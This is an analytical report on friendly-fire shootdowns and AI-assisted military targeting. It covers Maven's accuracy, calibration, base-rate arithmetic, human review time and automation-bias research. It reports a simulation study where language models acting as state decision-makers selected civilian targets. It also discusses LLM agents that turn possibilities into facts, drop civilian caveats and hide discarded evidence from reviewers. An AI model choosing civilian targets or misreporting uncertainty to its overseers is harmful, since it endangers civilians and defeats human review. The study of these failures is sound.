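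The group's legal officer spotted the error quickly, noticing friendly ("blue") tracks at 11:25 on what others had identified as an incoming cruise missile. A call then came over a voice circuit: "Stop shooting at us." According to the investigation, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, and TWZ reports that crew members ignored or didn't hear other calls to stop. The second missile left about a minute after the first, so even an order two minutes after the warning would have come too late for the jet it was fired at, though it could still have protected the third jet.

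The investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They also concluded that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, and that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. The legal officer's observation supports this, since at least one person could see a friendly identity when the cruiser fired. But the captain may not have had that identity on his own display, and investigators who know which signals were false can pick out the true ones much more easily than he could. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) also reports a finding that the crew relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

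Navy officials told reporters that the IFF problem affected other types of ship as well. They said the service had spent over $55 million on correcting faults in Aegis since the shootdown and had started 15 training initiatives. These figures don't show how often a friendly aircraft still appears without an identity. One senior official said he couldn't be fully confident that the Navy had addressed everything that could go wrong.

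### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

The US Central Command (CENTCOM) statement *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) says that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three F-15Es on the morning of 2 March, local time, during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. Kuwait acknowledged the incident, and the statement says the cause was under investigation. In September, Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service also lists the three jets as lost to friendly fire, which confirms the type of loss but not its cause.

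*The Wall Street Journal* reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles, though many readers had taken "air defences" to mean missiles on the ground. Zougla's Greek report, *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*, says the Journal's story relied on three people who knew the preliminary findings, and that Reuters couldn't verify it. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* says *Air & Space Forces Magazine* heard much the same from its own sources, and that Central Command declined to comment. The two publications may have spoken to the same people.

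Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur*, a Romanian summary of the *Journal*'s story, adds that Kuwaiti forces were on high alert and declared the F-15Es hostile when they appeared on radar. If so, the pilot may have received the wrong identity from someone else's air picture. This is weak evidence, because the summary doesn't say who made the declaration and Antena 3 got the story through another newspaper. It is not public whether the F-15Es replied to IFF or whether the Kuwaitis could see their Link 16 positions.

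Whoever fired, the loss of three jets in one incident is unlikely to have come from three separate mistakes. One wrong belief about a group of aircraft can apply to all of them, as it did on the Gettysburg.

### What would have stopped the missiles

| Case | What the automation did | What people did | What might have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Labelled a descending jet as an anti-radiation missile | Fired in self-defence within about a minute, with no view of the wider air picture | An IFF check after take-off, tighter criteria, or a data link to headquarters |
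| F/A-18, 2003 | Apparently labelled the jet as a ballistic missile | Little is public, though operators had learned to trust the software | More operator control, in the Defense Science Board's general view |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Left friendly jets without a friendly identity | Assumed that all aircraft had landed, fired twice, and gave no cease-fire order for almost five minutes | A warning about the faulty IFF, or a count of the jets still in the air |
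| F-15Es, 2026 | Not public | A Kuwaiti pilot fired three missiles, according to press reports | Unknown until investigators publish a cause |

The Patriot's computer misidentified the Tornado, while the Gettysburg's systems failed to identify the two F/A-18s in 2024, so the errors call for different remedies. Tighter criteria would have helped with the Tornado but not with the F/A-18s, which were only "unknown" until people decided they were missiles. Having a human in the loop didn't prevent either shootdown, because the Patriot crew and the Gettysburg's captain each decided to fire based on information they had little reason to doubt or didn't question.

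A stricter rule about when to fire isn't always safer. Suppose the silent aircraft in the earlier example, which has a 14% chance of being hostile, carries two people if it is friendly. Shooting it down would kill 1.7 friendly people on average. If the ship has no other defence, the average number of deaths from holding fire is 14% of the number a missile hit would kill. Shooting therefore loses fewer lives on average if a hit would kill more than 12 people, which a cruise missile can easily do to a warship. Ships do have shorter-range defences, which make waiting less dangerous, but a captain who fires at an aircraft that is probably friendly isn't necessarily being reckless.

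It is better to improve the defending crew's information before the attack, when nobody has to decide in a minute. After the Tornado inquiry, the head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended an IFF check between every aircraft and a control authority after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. If such a check found nine out of ten faults and aircrews repaired them or turned back, a 30% failure rate would fall to 3%. In the illustrative example, the chance that an aircraft that doesn't answer IFF is hostile would then rise from 14% to 63%.

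A check after take-off misses faults that start later in the flight and faults in the interrogating equipment. A ship can test its own equipment at the start of every watch by interrogating an aircraft it already knows to be friendly, such as its own helicopter. If the helicopter's reply doesn't appear on its track, the operators know that another aircraft may have replied even if its track shows no reply.

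## Errors that AI models introduce or amplify

The Patriot computer that misidentified the Tornado used criteria that engineers had written, so investigators could read them and see which were too broad. Instead of writing criteria, the developers of a machine-learning model train it on thousands of labelled images, adjusting millions of internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. If the model later mistakes a lorry for a missile launcher, nobody can find the fault by reading those numbers.

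### Images that differ from the training data

Suppose developers train a detector on drone footage of tanks in a desert in clear weather. Snow or netting can hide the outlines the model relies on. The model may also have learned to associate sand with tanks, if most of the tanks in the training images stood on sand. It could then miss a tank in a forest and flag a lorry in the desert. Testing on more footage from the same desert won't reveal this shortcut, because it works there too.

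Project Maven's first models performed poorly in the field. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that the team deployed them in Somalia at the end of 2017. The special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it, even though the developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. The operators later found some uses for it with a contractor's help, but more than half of its detections were wrong. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), also drawing on Manson, reports that the first models' accuracy was below 30%, and at times below 10%, in new terrain and uncertain conditions.

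The most commonly quoted accuracy figure for Maven is about 60%. Military Times used it in 2026, alongside 84% for human analysts and less than 30% for Maven in bad weather or poor visibility. It attributes the figures to Pentagon data in a Bloomberg report from February 2024. The passage in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in which a program picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite images and soldiers confirmed the choice. The 60% figure was published two years before the war with Iran, so it can't show how well Maven performed in that war.

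"Accuracy" is also unclear here, since it could mean the share of tanks the detector finds or the share of its detections that are correct. A score of 60% would mean missed tanks in the first case and false detections in the second. The comparison with people and the drop in bad weather are more informative than the 60% figure.

An enemy can also cause errors on purpose, by hiding targets or setting out decoys. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. He thinks it works better in large offensives, where vehicles are in the open. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which eight Marines got past a model trained to recognise Marines.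 Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box, and one pretended to be a fir tree. Decoys cause false detections, because a model can give a high score to an inflatable launcher of the right shape.

### Confidence scores that don't match the error rate

Most detectors attach a score to each detection, such as "launcher, 90%". The scores are calibrated if, for example, detections scored 90% are correct 90% of the time. Calibration is separate from accuracy. A detector that is right only half the time can still be useful if its scores are around 50%, because its users know to check.

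In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting model was about 25% accurate in real conditions, although it reported 90% confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed the result, blamed the errors on unsuitable training data and called the model "confidently wrong". A user who trusted its confidence scores would have expected about 10 errors in 100 detections, when there would have been about 75.

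A detector's confidence scores can be accurate on average but wrong in particular conditions. For example, a detector might give 1,000 detections a score of 80% each, and be correct on 765 of 900 in clear weather but only 35 of 100 in snow. It would pass an overall calibration test because 800 of the 1,000 are correct, even though a score of 80% in snow means a 35% chance of being right. Testers therefore need to check the scores separately for each kind of terrain and weather.

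A model's confidence score comes from the same learned parameters as its label, so users can't rely on the score to detect an unfamiliar object. A model whose only categories are "tank", "launcher" and "lorry" has to either ignore a combine harvester or fit it into one of them, and it may give the closest category a high score.

### A good detector over a large area

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false detections if it searches a large area with few real targets. Suppose a force is looking for 20 missile launchers in 10,000 km², and a detector examines satellite images of the area divided into a million squares, each 100 m across. It finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 0.1% of the empty squares, so it classifies 99.9% of all the squares correctly. Yet it flags about 1,000 empty squares and only 18 launchers.

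On average it flags 18 launchers and 1,000 empty squares. Only about 1.8% of its detections are real. The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

| Empty squares wrongly flagged | False detections | Launchers found | Share of detections that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 18 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 18 | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 18 | 15% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 18 | 64% |

The table assumes that the detector always finds 90% of the launchers. In practice, users reduce false alarms by ignoring detections below a certain score, and raising that score makes them miss more real launchers too.

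The same detector can look nearly perfect in testing. The odds that a detection is real are:

(share of launchers found ÷ share of empty squares flagged) × (number of launchers ÷ number of empty squares)

The first part is 0.9 ÷ 0.001, or 900. If half the squares in the test contain launchers, the second part is 1, so the odds are 900 to 1 and 99.9% of detections are correct. The real search has about 50,000 empty squares for every launcher, so the odds fall to 900 ÷ 50,000, or 0.018 to 1, and about 1.8% of detections are correct. A score calibrated on the test images would be badly wrong in the search even if the terrain, weather and launchers were identical.

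A second sensor helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If radar images confirm 90% of the launchers and reject 95% of the false detections, about 16 launchers and 50 false detections remain, so roughly a quarter of the remaining detections are real. But if most of the false detections are lorries the size of a launcher, the radar may confirm many of them.

### One mistake at every site

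Sites that use the same model tend to make the same mistakes, whereas analysts working separately at different sites may not all misread the same vehicle. Kraus reports that Maven had reached more than 60 sites in 2018, and it has spread much further since.

Suppose the chance of mistaking a new type of water tanker for a missile launcher is 10%, whether an analyst or a model examines it. The chance that two sites both make the mistake is:

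*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

Here *p*, the error rate at each site, is 0.1, and *ρ* is the correlation between the sites' errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. Two independent analysts are both wrong 1% of the time, compared with 8.2% when the correlation is 0.8. A second site that confirms a detection with the same model therefore adds little evidence.

If independent analysts and a shared model both have a 10% error rate, each will average six mistakes across 60 sites. The analysts would rarely make more than 12 in total, but the model could make none or 60. One correction can fix all 60 if someone still maintains the model. After Google left Project Maven in 2019, another company maintained the project's algorithms until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended the work.

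Faster targeting can also increase the number of mistakes if it leads to more strikes, not just earlier ones. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the United States struck 1,000 or more targets on the first day of the war with Iran, ten times what was possible before Maven. If 2% of targets are misidentified, 100 strikes include two mistakes and 1,000 include 20. Halving the error rate would still leave ten mistakes in 1,000 strikes, five times as many as in 100 strikes at the original rate. However, if the military would otherwise have carried out the same 1,000 strikes over ten days, halving the error rate would halve the number of mistakes.

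### Language models that change what a report says

A language model writes text in small pieces, choosing each from those likely to come next. Current models usually copy a short number correctly, but the process doesn't guarantee this. A miscopied or invented grid reference looks like a correct one. Crootof warns that language models "hallucinate answers" and are easily corrupted, though she gives no rate for either.

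Software can catch a miscopied coordinate by comparing every digit with the source. This doesn't help if the source describes two sites and the model attaches one site's coordinates to the other's description. In a safer design, the model never writes coordinates. It refers to a target by its permanent identifier, such as the `uid` in a Cursor on Target message, and an ordinary program looks up the position.

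Lost caveats are harder to catch. Suppose an analyst writes, "Possible launcher under netting, seen once through cloud. The building next door may be a clinic," and a model shortens this to "Launcher under netting". The model has turned a possibility into a fact and dropped the clinic. A program can detect an empty error field in a message, but it can't easily tell that a sentence used to contain the word "possible". Armed forces could reduce the problem by requiring separate fields for the analyst's confidence, the date of observation and nearby civilian sites, and barring the model from editing them.

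### Chains of agents

The risk grows when one model's summary becomes the next model's input. Davidovic describes a possible data-fusion system built from language-model agents. One agent writes a description of the situation, such as "we are now tracking trucks in an off-grid area", and passes it to others that reconcile speed readings, filter reports and draw conclusions. Each of these agents then interprets its own data in light of that description.

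If the description is wrong, the later parts can interpret contrary evidence to fit it. In one of Davidovic's examples, a drone shows four vehicles, a patrol reports "a small convoy", and an intercepted message mentions fuel for a number of trucks. She argues that an agent could treat a mismatch between these reports as significant in itself, where older software would average it out or discard it. This could reveal a hidden vehicle, but it could also lead an agent that has already classified its target as a military convoy to infer extra trucks that don't exist, when the patrol was watching different vehicles.

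Uncertainty can also disappear between the steps:

1. A detector is 70% sure that an object is a launcher.
2. A second agent is 80% sure that, if it is a launcher, it belongs to a certain enemy brigade.
3. A third agent is 90% sure that, if the launcher belongs to that brigade, the crew will fire it tonight.

Suppose three AI agents assess a possible launcher in turn, with confidence of 70%, 80% and 90%, and each assumes that the earlier conclusions are correct. The chance that all three conclusions are true is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 50%. If each agent passes only its conclusion to the next, the last one reports 90%. An operator who sees that figure cannot tell that the object may not be a launcher.

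Agents can also decide when to stop collecting evidence. Davidovic describes agents that task further sensors until they are confident enough to recommend a target. This is useful if the sensors look for evidence against the conclusion as well as for it. If the system only searches for confirmation and stops once it reaches 90% confidence, it will sometimes stop because of a chance run of favourable evidence. Davidovic's argument is conceptual, so it doesn't show how often any of these failures occurs.

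### Tests of AI-generated decisions

The US Air Force's DASH trials (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) have tested software that proposes responses to battlefield problems. In 2025 the trials compared the software with human teams on simulated problems. The software produced more options in seconds than the people did in minutes, but a general involved in the trials said that September that not all of the software's options were viable. The Air Force later reported that in a further trial the best software produced usable options more often than the human teams did. Both results are the Air Force's own accounts of simulations, and the later one describes the best of several programs rather than a typical one.

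A workable plan may still be unlawful. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three language models in 90 simulated international crises across three regions. The models acted as national decision-makers over many turns, choosing from a fixed list of actions. Drinkall counted how often they chose civilian targets and assigned each strike a simulated civilian casualty value.

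GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 all selected civilian targets in simulations, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 selected an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The average casualty value rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late turns, which suggests that a single-question test could miss some of the problem.

These were unmodified public models, and newer ones have since replaced them. Drinkall does not claim that the results predict how a system adapted for military use would behave. The simulations test which targets a model chooses, not whether it copies coordinates or caveats correctly. Their most useful result is the nearly fourfold difference between models on the same task, because it means replacing the language model in a targeting system could change what the system recommends.

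### The case that AI catches errors people miss

People make many of these mistakes without AI. Crootof cites a review of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian-harm incidents in Afghanistan. In 2021, during the withdrawal from Kabul, an American drone strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Maven was not used in the strike. A member of the Maven team later wrote that the ten would still be alive if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone video.

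Nobody can test that claim. Crootof blames confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret ambiguous information to fit what one already believes. A program that pointed out children near the target might have made the operators reconsider, but one that only labelled vehicles more accurately probably wouldn't have.

Another team member, who had witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot and that "the machine can't be worse than a human". Maven's published accuracy figures contradict the second claim. The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, says more cautiously that algorithms can examine more data than people but are not necessarily more accurate, and that they help most when the target has a definable signature.

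A less accurate detector can still improve the result if it makes different mistakes. If the old figures are read as shares of tanks found, people find 84% and Maven finds 60%. If their misses are independent, Maven finds 60% of the tanks that people miss, and together they find 93.6%. If camouflage hides the same tanks from both, the total may stay at 84%. Combining them also produces more false detections, because each adds its own.

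During an early American raid, a Maven algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. But finding more objects with AI doesn't always mean fewer mistakes, as an attack in the Syrian village of Barisha suggests. It took place in October 2019, while US forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty monitor Airwars, reports from Manson's book that Maven detected a vehicle human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack.

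The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection gave no information about who was inside. Without that detection, the three men might have driven past unnoticed.

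When software proposes new targets, its false detections can kill people. If a force uses the same technology only to raise objections to targets that people have already chosen, as in the proposed checks against public maps, a false alarm wastes time instead. There is therefore a stronger case that this second use reduces civilian harm.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's investigation, published in November 2026, looked for a benefit in Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in Somalia. It compares the two years before and after December 2017, when Maven's computer vision arrived at Baledogle airbase. Bot Mutiny gives these counts from the version in *The Intercept*:

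| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the threefold rise in deaths comes from the number of strikes, which increased 2.4 times, while deaths per strike rose by about a third. The change from one strike in seven to one in five is weak evidence by itself, because a difference that large would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time if strikes are independent of each other.

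*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026, *The Intercept*) concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reading of the death counts. The counts also don't show that Maven caused the extra deaths, although the headline might suggest it did, and the article acknowledges that other factors contributed.

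The most important of these was a rule change in 2017, when the Trump administration declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, a strike there required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The Nation's *Death From Above* adds that the change allowed the military to attack anyone it considered a member of the armed group al-Shabaab. Previously, the person also had to pose a threat to the United States. Fewer agencies had to vet an attack, and officers lower in the chain of command could approve it. Any of these changes could increase both the number of strikes and the harm from each one.

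The new rules were in place by about the end of March 2017, so they covered roughly eight months of the two years "before Maven". The two years "after Maven" include a period when the operators had disconnected the software. The comparison therefore does not separate strict rules from loose ones, or strikes with AI from strikes without it.

Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism examined 884 air operations and also linked civilian casualties to the rules for authorising strikes, according to Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*. On 1 April 2018, after Maven's arrival and under the looser rules, a US drone crew attacked a pickup near El Buur and killed 22-year-old Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) reports that the task force had watched live video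 of people getting into the vehicle and had mistaken the woman and child for an adult man. There is no public evidence that AI contributed.

Even the number of deaths is disputed. According to The Intercept (2020), US Africa Command, which ran the operations, maintained in 2020 that more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia had caused only two civilian casualties, Luul and Mariam. Airwars' minimum for the two years after Maven's arrival is about 40 times as high, though it relies on reports of alleged strikes, some of which may be wrong.

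A better comparison would require knowing which strikes used AI and what it contributed to each. The Pentagon rarely discloses this, and it may not always keep track. On 2 and 3 February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. According to Airwars, US Central Command's chief technology officer said that month that Maven had helped identify the targets. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) names Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, as the first known civilian to die in strikes that officials acknowledged had used AI. Central Command said it "did not know" when asked about the use of AI in those strikes.

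## What a human reviewer can catch before a strike

In every accident described so far, a person decided to fire. Officials who defend AI in targeting still offer human approval as their main assurance. Human review can work, because an analyst who notices a playground in an image can stop a strike. But a reviewer needs enough time, information that doesn't come from the faulty record, the skill to recognise a mistake, and the authority to refuse.

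### Approval, veto and limits set beforehand

A system with a human in the loop strikes only after a person approves, while a system with a human on the loop proceeds unless a supervisor stops it. A commander can also set limits beforehand, such as an area, a time window and the permitted kinds of target, and let a weapon operate within them.

Approval and veto differ most when supervisors are overloaded. Suppose a system proposes 100 targets in an hour and the supervisor has time to examine ten. If each strike needs approval, the other 90 wait, unless the supervisor starts approving them without examining them. If the supervisor only has a veto, the other 90 go ahead unexamined. A veto makes more sense against incoming missiles, where waiting is dangerous.

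Limits set beforehand restrict how much damage a mistake can do, and they still work if the weapon loses its data link. But they don't catch individual mistakes. A weapon allowed to attack any missile launcher within a two-kilometre square can still attack a lorry there that looks like one.

The Pentagon appears to expect humans to move from approving actions towards supervising them. It revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that a new chapter contrasts today's systems, in which "a human initiates actions", with future ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the official was describing the present and the chapter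 is about the future. The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI, but doesn't provide them.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a human in the loop. A commander can exercise that judgment by deciding to launch a weapon that will later select its own target.

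| Kind of weapon | What the operator does | Senior review required? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects each target or a specific group of targets | No |
| Supervised autonomous, defending bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as missiles | Watches, and can stop an engagement | No |
| Autonomous, using only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | Activates it | No |
| Any other autonomous weapon | Activates it, after which it selects and engages targets | Yes, before development and again before fielding |

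The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may find, track, identify and rank targets, and even time the shot, as long as an operator keeps control over which ones to engage. The operator has to choose a specific target or group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not just a model of tank.

Some of the requirements are directly relevant to data errors. A weapon that can't finish an engagement within the intended time and area must stop or request operator input again. Before a weapon that needs senior review is fielded, officials must confirm that someone will monitor its data inputs for changes that could cause failures.

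Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive doesn't make clear what an "appropriate level" of judgment is or who decides. The wording is vague for a practical reason, since a gun that defends a ship against missiles can't work under the same rules as a bomber attacking a building. But the vagueness also makes it hard to show that anyone has violated the directive.

The directive leaves a larger gap for targeting data because it excludes systems that aren't weapons. An AI decision-support system such as Maven therefore seems to fall outside it, even when the directive covers the missile that receives Maven's coordinates. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that can select and engage targets without further human input. This would cover a future Maven that orders strikes by itself, but it wouldn't clearly cover Maven as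 Palantir describes it, with people approving each target. The kind of error made at Minab could therefore remain outside the directive.

The directive may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. CSIS dates the order to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September, but no revised directive appears to be public. Just Security argued that the update should tighten the definitions, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons. Congress has also considered writing parts of the directive into law, but according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill, like the directive, doesn't spell out what human judgment would involve.

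Written policy is also weak evidence of what developers do. In October the Government Accountability Office published a survey of officials working on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Officials on four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, which are separate from the directive. The office that helps teach those principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. The survey covered a small sample of more than 300 projects, and some of those surveyed were at an early stage.

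### How long a reviewer has

Witnesses told Congress at a hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Speed is one concern, since a single team that reviews 1,000 targets in 24 hours has about 86 seconds for each. If twenty teams split those targets, they have about 29 minutes for each.

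Reports cited by Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, put the early pace in Iran at about 5,000 targets in 96 hours, and the Pentagon's future ambition at up to 1,000 an hour:

| Pace | Time per target, one team | Time per target, 20 teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in 24 hours | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 5,000 in 96 hours | 69 seconds | 23 minutes |
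| 1,000 in one hour | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds |

The military would need 500 teams working at once, plus relief teams, to spend half an hour reviewing each target when targets arrive at the fastest pace.

These figures are averages, and targets don't arrive evenly. If 100 of the day's 1,000 targets reach the 20 teams within one hour, each team has 12 minutes per target. The reported figures from Iran don't prove that anyone approved a target in 86 seconds, because staff may have examined a fixed site for days before the war began. But a fast campaign leaves less time for the last check before a strike, when a reviewer could notice that something has changed.

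Woodcock and Dorsey argue that delays which look inefficient give people room to verify and doubt, but this helps only if people use the time to check something. A useful measure would be the number of minutes a reviewer spends comparing the target with evidence, but the Pentagon hasn't published one.

### Whether the reviewer can see the error

Two reviewers who each miss 10% of errors will both miss only 1% if their misses are independent. But if an error is in a record that both rely on, they will both miss it nearly every time, and so will a third reviewer who uses the same record.

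Some real targeting errors are visible to a reviewer and others are not. In a hypothetical set of 100 bad targets, 80 might have faults that a careful person could see in the file or the image, such as a point plotted on the wrong side of a river. The other 20 would look correct because the shared record is wrong.

| Check | Visible errors missed | Record errors missed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
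| One reviewer | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Two independent reviewers | 0.8 | 20 | 20.8 |
| Three independent reviewers | 0.08 | 20 | 20.1 |
| Two reviewers and a new source that exposes 15 of the record errors | 0.8 | 5 | 5.8 |

Adding the third reviewer catches less than one extra error, while checking the new source catches 15. Armed forces that want better review should therefore often pay for a fresh image or a call to someone who knows the area before they add another reviewer.

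Software can also narrow what a reviewer sees. Davidovic argues that language-model agents take over deciding what to look for next and interpreting what the sensors return, two tasks that make human judgment meaningful. In her example, a commander tells an agent that one of several trucks may hold a hostage and asks it to find out which. The agent detects a little blue, matching the hostage's clothing, in images from three cameras and names a truck. The commander can approve or reject this answer but has not seen what the agent ignored. Davidovic concludes that such agents are incompatible with human judgment when armed forces use them to merge data or manage battles in lethal operations.

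Commanders have always depended on staff who filter evidence for them, but a commander can question a staff officer, and several officers may disagree with one another. An AI agent could also display the evidence it discarded and alternative explanations, which would give the reviewer something to check. The argument that human judgment becomes empty depends heavily on whether reviewers would use such a display, which experiments would need to test.

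### Competence and the authority to refuse

A military lawyer can judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive but may not notice that an image is misaligned. An imagery analyst may notice the misalignment but not know that the building's owner has changed. If both are told only to "review the target", each may assume that the other has checked for these errors.

Someone must also act on the reviewer's doubts. An intelligence officer voiced doubts about the building in Belgrade, but the strike went ahead. Senior commanders could have refused targets before the Minab strike, but CNN's sources said they approved them despite the warnings and that target vetting was optional.

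A review prevents a bad strike only if the reviewer has enough time, has useful independent information and recognises the error, and the refusal then stops the strike. Suppose each condition is met in 90% of the cases that met the previous ones. The review then prevents 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the bad strikes. If refusals stop only 20% of the strikes, because commanders usually override them, the figure drops to about 15%, even though the reviewer's analysis is just as good.

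### Experiments on deference to machines

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it or believing contrary evidence. Crootof calls it a primary cause of the Vincennes disaster and writes that the ship's combat system mislabelled the airliner. The official inquiry supports a different reading, because the F-14 label came from an operator and the system's altitude data was right. The Patriot crews of 2003, who had learned to trust a computer's label, are a better example. Accidents rarely show what people would have done without the machine, so experiments are useful here.

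In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some had only gauges, and others also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed about 59% of the events it failed to mention, while students with only gauges noticed about 97% of the same events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, most students followed the recommendation even though gauges they knew to be reliable showed it was wrong.

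The missed events resemble what Bloomberg's sources described at US Central Command, where some staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. Students without the aid missed 3% of events, and students with it missed 41% of the events it didn't mention. So if people notice everything an aid flags, they miss more events with it than without it once the aid itself misses more than about 7% of events (0.03/0.41). That threshold comes from students in a simulator and will differ for analysts, but armed forces could measure their own.

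*Aircrews and Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 2001), a later study of professional pilots, found that crews of two were as prone to these errors as pilots working alone. Neither training about automation bias nor on-screen prompts to verify the information made a measurable difference. This suggests that adding a second reviewer and a warning box may not fix the problem.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who, according to NOTUS, was tasked with updating Directive 3000.09 in 2022, has studied how people defer to AI in a military setting. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after receiving advice, which came from a human analyst in some groups and an AI system in others. People with the least experience of AI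 were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to defer to it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

This suggests that a one-hour introduction to a targeting system could make its users defer to it more. But Horowitz and Kahn didn't randomly assign people's knowledge of AI, so something else about those with a little knowledge might explain the result. The participants were also members of the public, who faced no consequences if they chose wrongly.

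In Holbrook and colleagues' *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), participants in a simulated drone mission briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall which was which and decide whether to fire. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decisions, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

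Holbrook and colleagues deliberately made the images hard to remember. Deferring to a second opinion is reasonable when you are unsure and believe the adviser is competent, and the participants had no good way to discover that this one was useless. A reviewer who sees only a label and a confidence score is in a similar position, but a reviewer with a clear, recent image has a basis for disagreeing. The experiments support giving reviewers independent evidence more strongly than they support any claim about how often soldiers defer in war.

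### The claims about Lavender

The most disputed account of superficial review concerns Lavender, an Israeli system used in the war in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the Israeli magazine +972 that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, mostly of low rank (Abraham, 2024). One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers also said the military had checked a sample and knew that about 10% of the identifications were wrong.

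The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it is lawful.

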